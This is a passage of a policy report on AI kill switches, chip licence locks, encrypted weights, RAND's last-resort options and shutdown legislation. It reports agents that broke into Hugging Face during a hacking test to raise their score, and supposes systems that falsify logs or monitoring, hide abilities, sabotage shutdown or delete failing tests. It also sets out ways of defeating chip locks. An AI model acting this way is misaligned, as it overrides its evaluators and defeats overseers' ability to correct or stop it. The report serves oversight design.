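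Disconnecting data centres suddenly can also disrupt the electricity grid. In July 2024, a fault in Virginia led data centres to drop about 1.5 gigawatts of demand at once, leaving a large surplus of electricity. The grid operator and the local utility had to reduce power stations' output to avoid cascading blackouts, according to the climate group C3's summary of a Reuters report. An emergency order to disconnect several large sites could have a similar effect if the grid operator had no time to prepare.

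Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system whose hardware people can locate. They imagine a firm that licenses a closed model, fine-tunes it for hacking and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the altered version, and nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials. Even then, a power cut works only if officials can find the agent and issue an order before it moves to other computers.

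Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable system could make several safeguards fail together by deceiving staff or falsifying monitoring data. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures were unrelated. If one deception can defeat all four, the chance that they all fail may be close to one in ten.

### Chips that run only with a licence

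A chip licence is the most developed proposal for a true fail-safe. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that states how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Similar technology already exists. Intel sells licences that unlock features of its processors, and many computers won't start if their basic software lacks the maker's digital signature.

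Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version that could be added to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls them. Each licence is for one chip, has a number that the chip accepts only once, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week of continuous use on an H100. Petrie thought chip makers might deliver such an update within a year, but an attacker with good equipment and physical access to the chip might still defeat it.

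Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, has since designed a stronger version for future chips. Thousands of small locks sit among each chip's circuits, and each lock controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the lock's allowance is zero and its operation doesn't work.
2. The lock generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
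3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The lock checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the lock blocks its operation until a new licence arrives.

The authority can shut a chip down by no longer sending it permission, without having to send an "off" signal that a thief could block by keeping the chip offline.

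Forgery is difficult because making a valid signature requires the secret key. A thief who takes a chip apart will find only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. The random number prevents reuse, since an old licence won't match a new number. The owner can therefore carry the messages to and from the authority, even on a disk, but can't cheat by changing them.

An attacker could try to disable the locks themselves, using lasers, voltage spikes or tools that edit microscopic circuits. The chip is useful only if nearly all the locked operations work, so the attacker has to disable nearly every lock without damaging the circuits beside it. If a chip had 1,000 locks and an attacker had a 99% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling them all would be about one in 23,000.

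That calculation assumes the locks fail independently. A flaw in a shared design could open all of them at once, so Petrie suggests combining several designs in the same chip, including some that don't use cryptography. 10,000 locks would cover only about 0.5% of an H100.

The secret key would be a tempting target. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that switches built into chips could attract hackers. Anyone who stole the key could license every chip that trusted it, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable those chips. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places. Backups reduce the risk of losing a key, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

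### How long should a licence last?

With 30-day licences, a chip seized just after a renewal can keep working for up to 30 days. Shorter licences reduce that time but make lawful users more dependent on the licensing service. The next table assumes 10 million chips whose licences expire at evenly spaced times, and owners who renew only at the last moment.

| Licence period | Longest a seized chip keeps working | Lawful chips halted by a one-day outage | Renewals per second |
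|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | All | 167,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | All | 116 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14% | 17 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3% | 4 |

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested the one-minute version to Hall. It is the only one of the four that could stop an agent during a fast attack. But if the licensing service failed for a few minutes, every licensed chip in the world would stop.

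Owners can protect themselves against outages by renewing early. If they renew 30-day licences with ten days left, an outage of up to ten days will not stop their chips. But the new licence should replace the old one. In Petrie's later design, it adds to the remaining allowance, so a chip could accumulate 40 days unless the designers set a cap.

How long a licence should last depends on the danger. At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, 10,000 seized H100s could do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, enough to reach the training limit in some proposed treaties. A daily licence would limit them to about 3.5 × 10²³. But running a finished model can do serious harm within hours. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, so even a weekly licence could have expired too late to stop such an attack.

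In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its current allowance when it loses power, so a thief who unplugs it and takes it away needs another licence to use it. The full licence period matters more when someone takes over a running data centre or when the owner stops obeying the rules. Such an owner could also make the licence last longer by leaving the chips idle, since the allowance counts work rather than days. The reset also inconveniences lawful users, because after an ordinary power cut every chip in the building needs a new licence before it can resume work.

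Frequent renewals could also help someone leak data from a guarded site. Petrie estimates that each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip. If 10,000 chips renewed daily, they would send 100 megabytes a day, and leaking a terabyte of weights would take 27 years. With renewals every minute, it would take a week. A thief would first have to tamper with the chips so that the messages carried weights instead of random numbers, but a laboratory trying to keep out a capable state would have to consider this risk.

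### The dispute over chip licences

Supporters of chip licences often call them a "pause button". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that licences could renew automatically in normal times, but that a regulator or treaty body could refuse renewal in high-risk situations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls that governments could place on data centres. Petrie argues that chip makers might accept licences if this let them sell to customers who are now off limits.

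The Center for Data Innovation opposes AI kill switches in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024). It considers licences much broader and more controversial than a "fixed set", which limits how many chips a customer can connect. A fixed set would let small users keep working without asking permission, but it wouldn't let a regulator stop a chip later.

Past government involvement in chip security has also created distrust. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, supports more research on such mechanisms but recalls the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials access private data. A licence doesn't have to reveal what a chip is computing, but if one government controlled the keys, it could shut down another country's AI industry. Foreign buyers would then have good reason to choose chips without locks. Sharing the keys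 among several governments would reassure these buyers, but one government could then block a stop or a renewal.

Even if everyone agreed to it immediately, the stronger design would take years to reach most data centres, because engineers would have to build the locks into new chips and owners would have to replace the millions of advanced AI chips already in use. Firmware updates could cover some existing chips sooner, but a government that wanted to keep its chips unlocked could refuse the update or attack the weaker protection.

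### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Developers could also use confidential computing to lock the model itself, by encrypting its weights and giving the key only to approved chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate security processor to AI chips. The processor could require the weights to be encrypted before they leave the device, possibly so that only specific devices can decrypt them.

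A thief who copied the encrypted file would then be unable to run the model. The developer could also require a licence, so that approved chips could no longer use the weights once it lapsed. Unlike an ordinary chip licence, this would stop one model without halting everything else on the chip.

The protection is fragile, however, because it has to work on every approved chip. If an attacker extracts the decrypted weights from a single chip, the copy will run on any suitable hardware, whereas defeating one chip's licence locks gives an attacker the use of only that chip. According to the proposal, early versions may have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules.

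Encryption also can't help with weights that are already public. A developer could publish a new model in a form that runs only on approved chips, but users would lose the freedoms they choose open-weight models for.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate order arrives and never otherwise, two demands that designers call "always" and "never". In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. A permissive action link is a lock inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The soldiers guarding the weapon don't have the code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

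Other devices guard against accidents. A "strong link" blocks electricity from reaching the detonators until it receives a distinctive signal. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can defeat the strong link. The weak link is a fail-safe because nobody has to notice the fire or give an order.

Chip locks use some of these ideas. Weapon designers bury the lock deep inside the bomb so that a thief who tries to bypass it will probably break something the bomb needs. Petrie similarly places each lock beside circuits the chip can't work without. In both cases, the authority that grants permission keeps the secret, not whoever holds the device.

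But a nuclear weapon normally sits unused, so its lock can stay closed without disrupting anything, whereas AI chips run around the clock. If 10 million chips renewed their licences daily and one renewal in a million failed by mistake, about ten chips would stop wrongly each day. A training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted roughly every ten days, which engineers could handle because they already restart large runs after ordinary faults. But if each chip had 1,000 locks, each lock would have to be about 1,000 times more reliable to keep interruptions that rare. Adding locks therefore makes it harder to keep authorised chips running, even though it helps prevent unauthorised use.

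Governments sometimes choose weaker controls even for nuclear weapons. Crews of Britain's Trident submarines can launch without a code from outside, because they might have to fire after an attack had destroyed the government. Armed forces and hospitals could similarly demand AI chips that keep working if the licensing service disappears. Each exemption would be reasonable by itself, but it would also create a supply of chips that no authority could shut down.

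A permissive action link also protects a weapon that stays in one place until someone moves it and usually belongs to the government that holds the codes. An AI model can run on many chips with different owners, some of them in rival countries. Locking some chips does not stop copies of the model from running on unlocked ones.

### Four test cases

Misuse of a hosted model is the easiest case, because the provider can immediately cut off the attacker's access by closing their account. A chip licence adds nothing here, since the provider's chips are legitimately licensed. But the account may be one of thousands that a reseller controls, and some attackers use models from several providers at once. Closing an account also doesn't remove malicious programs that the model wrote and the attacker has already installed on victims' computers.

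A runaway agent inside a company is harder to stop, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI could have stopped the agents by ending the test, but it didn't understand in time what they were doing. Short-lived credentials and test jobs that end unless a person renews them would be a cheap fail-safe. They would work even if nobody noticed anything wrong, as long as staff didn't approve renewals automatically and the agents couldn't approve their own.

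Encrypting a model's weights is the best protection against theft, as long as the thief never gets the key. Chip licences help only if the thief uses licensed chips and the authority knows which ones to refuse, which it might learn from the registers that inspectors would use to track chips. If the thief rents chips, the data centre's operator may be able to intervene. None of these measures would stop a state that steals a model and runs it on its own chips.

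An open-weight model on thousands of machines is the hardest case, because most of its users have done nothing wrong and no one has a list of the machines. Papernot told AFP that if an AI system spread as a computer worm, defenders would have to stop every copy simultaneously, "device by device by device". If they found and stopped 99% of the copies on 5,000 machines, 50 would remain, and any of those could replace the ones they stopped. Making a model resist harmful fine-tuning might slow misuse, but it wouldn't stop a copy already in use.

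Petrie suggests that future chip locks might permit only particular weights or approved tasks. A regulator could then forbid a model without shutting down the chips. But if the chips identified the model by a fingerprint of its weights, a user could evade the ban by changing a few weights, which would change the fingerprint. Permitting only models on an approved list would prevent this, but every small company and researcher would need permission before running a new model.

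Some open-weight models are easier to stop because they are so large. GLM-5.3 needs about ten H100s just to hold its weights at one byte each, so most copies probably run in data centres or on expensive company machines, whose operators could remove a dangerous version if asked. Models small enough to fit on a laptop are practically impossible to recall.

### RAND's global last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the government's continuity. Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) object to planning around such scenarios. They argue that good science fiction makes for bad policy, and want regulation to focus on concrete problems. Vermeer's study is still useful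 to sceptics because it finds serious faults in all three options it examines.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would induce high voltages in wires and could destroy electronic equipment. But each explosion would produce a field above 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii, would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, so computers inside one might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

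Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that carry traffic, but many of those companies are abroad. It has more influence over the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day without the root servers. A capable AI could avoid lookups by using numerical addresses directly.

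Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be even harder. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Cutting the busiest connections would slow the AI's spread, but the AI could use private links and satellites instead. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

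Vermeer also considers using AI against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But strict limits on the hunter might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it might become a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

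None of these options is reliable, so Vermeer emphasises prevention and plans made with other countries before a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Governments could agree in advance whom to call at data centres, network companies and foreign ministries, and could practise local shutdowns. This would cost far less than any of the global options, and the same contacts would be useful in smaller incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

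## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and under what rules?

Officials may know which data centre to contact but lack the legal power to make its owner switch anything off. American officials can't count on cutting the power quickly, although Axios' report on AI kill switches quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts.

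The American government already had to improvise in June 2026, when it used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreigners away from two new models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month. Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country, so they are a poor guide to when a government should stop a model or what it owes the people who rely on it.

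### The choices a rule has to make

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The company that runs a model can act fastest and knows the most about the model, but it loses money by stopping, and its own mistake may have caused the problem. Ministers answer to the public for its safety, but they may also want to punish a company they dislike. Judges are more independent but usually slower, and few could interpret a model's logs overnight. A law could combine the three by making the company responsible for acting at once, letting an official order a short stop if the company doesn't, and requiring a judge to approve anything longer.

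The evidence an official needs should depend on how much the order would disrupt. The formula for deciding when to retaliate against a suspected attacker, *C* / (*B* + *C*), works here too. Suppose that stopping a hacking agent would do $1 billion of good (*B*). If wrongly suspending a customer's account would do $10,000 of harm (*C*), a 1 in 100,000 chance that the suspicion is right is enough to justify the suspension. If shutting the whole model down for a day would cost its customers $500 million, the official should be at least 33% sure that the danger is real. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also differ enormously between narrow and broad orders, so a single standard of proof can't suit both.

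Feldgoise and colleagues similarly argue that blocking an attacker who misuses a commercial model may take only a filter on some network addresses, while an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once. An order should therefore name the action it requires, since "shut down the model" could mean ending one customer's session or deleting every running copy.

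Suspending a shutdown order during an appeal could leave a dangerous system running for days, but enforcing it means that an innocent company harmed by a mistaken order has to wait for somebody to correct it. The usual compromise in emergencies is to enforce the order immediately but let it expire soon unless a court extends it.

The people who depend on the system have the least say over a shutdown. A hospital or tax office may have done nothing wrong and may learn of the order only when its software stops working.

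### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

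The Act would cover a company that meets three conditions. The company must run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system. It must offer that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have taken in at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

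Read literally, the revenue test would exclude many of the newest models. A model released in February 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its maker would not meet the test for that model until January 2028, however well it sold. A court might close this gap by deciding that "such technology" means all of a company's large models together. CISA could also close it, because the Act requires the agency to revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. CISA would have to revise the $100 million threshold too, because better training methods will soon bring equally capable models below it.

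A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

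- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the Act calls a loss of control.

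The order must be proportionate to the incident, but it can go as far as a complete shutdown. The company has to preserve the weights and records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a mistaken order could last a week before the company gets even an implied answer. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Enforcing the order during an appeal is reasonable in an emergency, but the Act sets no expiry date for orders. It also sets no deadline for the required report to Congress and gives customers no right to appeal.

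Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine would cost it much less than stopping. The secretary also has to give the company notice and a hearing before fining it. For the largest companies, the greater threat is probably that the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

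### Does someone have to be harmed first?

An order requires an incident that has already occurred, but the incident needn't be harmful. For example, a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. CISA could act on an early sign like this without waiting for ten deaths, so the requirement is a less serious flaw than it may seem in a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

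This makes the Act both too broad and too narrow. Models misbehave in small ways so often that a secretary who wanted an excuse for an order could probably find one, and the word "proportionate" would be the main limit on what the secretary could do. Yet a convincing warning about a model that hasn't misbehaved would not be enough to justify an order. The June restrictions came about because of the discovery of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't match any of the four incidents, so the Act would probably not have authorised them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the Act as an answer to those restrictions.

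Congress could correct both faults by defining loss of control more narrowly and adding a separate power to act on strong evidence of imminent danger, with orders that expire within days. The Act already uses the phrase "credible risk" for the gentler measures a company might be required to have ready, but not for the secretary's power to give orders.

### Would the Hugging Face intrusion count?

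Lieu's office says the Act also addresses the attack on Hugging Face. This is doubtful, because the Act's definitions of an incident and of loss of control both exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or having it attack something, to discover its flaws. OpenAI has said the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills.

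The Act counts something as red-teaming only if it takes place in "a controlled environment", so Hugging Face could reply that the intrusion doesn't qualify because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But "other structured testing" carries no such condition, and the Act doesn't define it. Much would then depend on the word "outside". Hugging Face's servers were clearly outside the test if the word refers to a place, but if it refers to an activity, the agents were still taking the test, since they broke in to get a better score. The sponsors' stated purpose favours counting the intrusion, but the wording gives OpenAI's lawyers a good argument for excluding it. One more sentence in the Act would settle the question by ending the exclusion when a system enters a computer that its testers have no permission to use.

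A further difficulty is that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. A company earns nothing from a model it offers to no one, so on a literal reading the Act doesn't cover such a model. That is a large gap if developers keep their strongest systems for internal use.

Even a better definition would not have stopped this attack, because a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the Act had been in force and had covered tests, OpenAI would have had until 20 July to report its discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then. For agents that can cause damage within hours, the law would need a much shorter deadline, at least for a brief first warning.

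### Models that people only download

A developer that only publishes weights for download doesn't seem to offer its model through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". Lieu likewise says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. The sponsors haven't ruled out adding these models to an alert system later.

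If a large company sells access to an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers, the Act could apply to that service, but not to other people's copies of the model.

CISA could try to extend the Act by rule, since it has to consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions. But because developers can't shut down other people's copies, applying the shutdown requirement to open-weight models would effectively ban releasing the weights of any model above the threshold. Congress should make a decision that large, after an open debate about the drawbacks, rather than leave it to an agency's annual update. However, leaving these models out gives companies that fear shutdown orders another reason to publish their weights or build on someone else's.

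### The other proposals

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but let the company decide whether to use it. The act appears to be Senate bill 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the proposals. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

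Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, which would have the US standards agency NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents. That Act would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown, but its standards could help make an order workable.

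In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 September 2026 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directed a state agency to consult national experts and advise him by 16 November on whether legally requiring a kill switch would be feasible and effective. Independent organisations would regularly check that each switch worked, which is valuable because a company might otherwise discover only in an emergency that its switch had stopped working. But the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving these organisations, and the legislature would still have to pass a law.

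The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026). The headline of Hale's report, "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US", suggests the argument that a British switch would be useless against American models. Britain can't stop a model running in Texas, but it could require companies to be able to cut off the model's access to British customers and networks, or to stop copies in British data centres.

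| Proposal | Who would decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Company, or Secretary of Homeland Security by order | Introduced in July, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | Company | Blocked from fast passage in September, not passed |
| Kean's AI Emergency Button Act, House | Presumably the company, as in the Senate bill of that name | Introduced in September, not passed |
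| California's executive order | Not yet decided | Advice due in November, no requirement in force |
| British kill switch | Nobody | Refused in September |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, for models on the EU market | In force, but its reach over tests is in dispute |

Congress has little time left to pass the American bills. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) already wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

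### Does the EU's law reach models under test?

The EU already has something close to the power to order a shutdown. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

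The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the summer's hacking tests.

The Commission can draw some answers from the Act's text. The exemption covers only activity before a model's release, so it is a weak defence for a company that was testing a model already on sale. It also excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the agents were attacking real companies. A developer could respond that the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, whereas these agents were supposed to stay inside a simulation. On that reading, the Act would impose duties on a company that plans a careful trial with real users but not on one that accidentally lets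 an agent escape. That would be a strange result for a safety law, but judges may think that only legislators can change it.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### Objections to a government switch

There is good reason to fear that governments will abuse a shutdown power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, once the secretary has found an incident, the secretary can order the suspension of any account he or she identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. A hostile official could use that power against a newspaper or a political campaign that relies on the model. The Act also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder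 for outsiders to judge whether an order had good grounds.

Supporters reply that companies can't always be trusted to stop themselves. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, points out that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed shutdown capability, though those voters may not want the government to be able to order its use. Kennedy's bill separates the capability from the power to order its use, but it would do little about a company that refuses to stop. Short shutdown orders with published reasons, which only a judge could extend, would deal with such a company at less risk of abuse.

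Others worry that a switch would give attackers a new target. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that it would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure. This objection is strongest against a button that the government could press remotely. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary sends an order and the company's staff carry it out, using controls that most providers of hosted models already have. An attacker could still forge an order, so companies would need a secure way to verify orders. An attacker could also manipulate a model into causing a large incident, hoping that officials would shut it down for everybody. Ordering the company to close only the attacker's accounts would defeat that plan.

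Paul's main objection was about people who depend on AI systems. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill they almost certainly wouldn't, because a medical practice doesn't sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of access to a model. But they could lose the software if its provider received a shutdown order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses.

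The Act deals with this only partly. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and it may require moving customers to a backup or earlier version. Users hear about an order as soon as practicable, which could be after the system has stopped. A better rule would require providers to keep a list of customers whose work affects people's safety, and to give those customers a tested substitute. Hospitals and agencies would also have to practise working without the model, as many already practise for power cuts. This would cost money, but they need the same preparation for an ordinary breakdown.

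Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, another group backing the bill, argues that shutdown controls would let companies deploy AI faster, much as good brakes let people drive fast. He may be right about customers such as banks, which want proof that they can stop an agent. But controls that customers can use themselves give them that reassurance more directly than controls reserved for a minister.

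### Orders that cross borders

An American order can affect people far beyond the United States, as it did Anthropic's foreign customers in June. If a provider runs its model centrally, switching it off in one country may switch it off everywhere. Foreign customers have no vote in American elections and, under Lieu's bill, no right of appeal. Yet the same order can't reach a foreign company's model or a stolen copy in another country. The bill lets CISA investigate abroad where the law permits, but it gives the secretary no power over a data centre in Shanghai.

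Rival states could close this gap by sharing control of a shutdown switch. Suppose five governments hold the keys for renewing chip licences, and each renewal needs *k* of their five signatures. Any 6 − *k* governments could then stop the chips by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Any government can shut down everyone's AI |
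| 4 | 2 | Two allies can do so |
| 3 | 3 | Three governments can outvote the other two |
| 1 | 5 | Any government can keep a dangerous system running |

If only the United States and China sign authorizations for chips to keep running, the rule can require either both signatures or just one. If it requires both, each country can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If it requires one, neither country can stop any chips alone. A treaty could provide that a refusal always applies to both countries' chips, so that a government could stop its rival's chips only by stopping its own too. This would discourage frivolous use, but it would not reassure the country that depended more on AI, which would lose more from every stop.

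Neither government is likely to accept a shared shutdown switch for systems that its armed forces or hospitals rely on. A rival could shut them down just before an attack, and each side would suspect the other of keeping a secret stock of unlocked chips, which inspectors can't yet rule out. The two governments might accept a shared switch for something much narrower, such as a jointly monitored data centre running a model that both consider dangerous.

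A promise by each state to stop its own runaway systems is more realistic. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1971. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and to try to make the weapon harmless, but neither gave the other its codes.

An equivalent for AI could use the planned incident channel between China and the United States. A government that traced an attack to the other's territory would send the network addresses and ask for the system to be stopped within, say, six hours. The other government would order the data centre to stop the system and preserve the logs, without having to admit who was responsible. The victim could often confirm from its own networks that the attack had ended.

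Each government would first need the power to order a shutdown within its own borders. Lieu's bill would provide only part of that power, because it covers orders to large providers of AI models but not to the owner of a rented data centre. The arrangement would also fail if the government receiving the request had launched the attack itself, though its refusal would give the victim more evidence.
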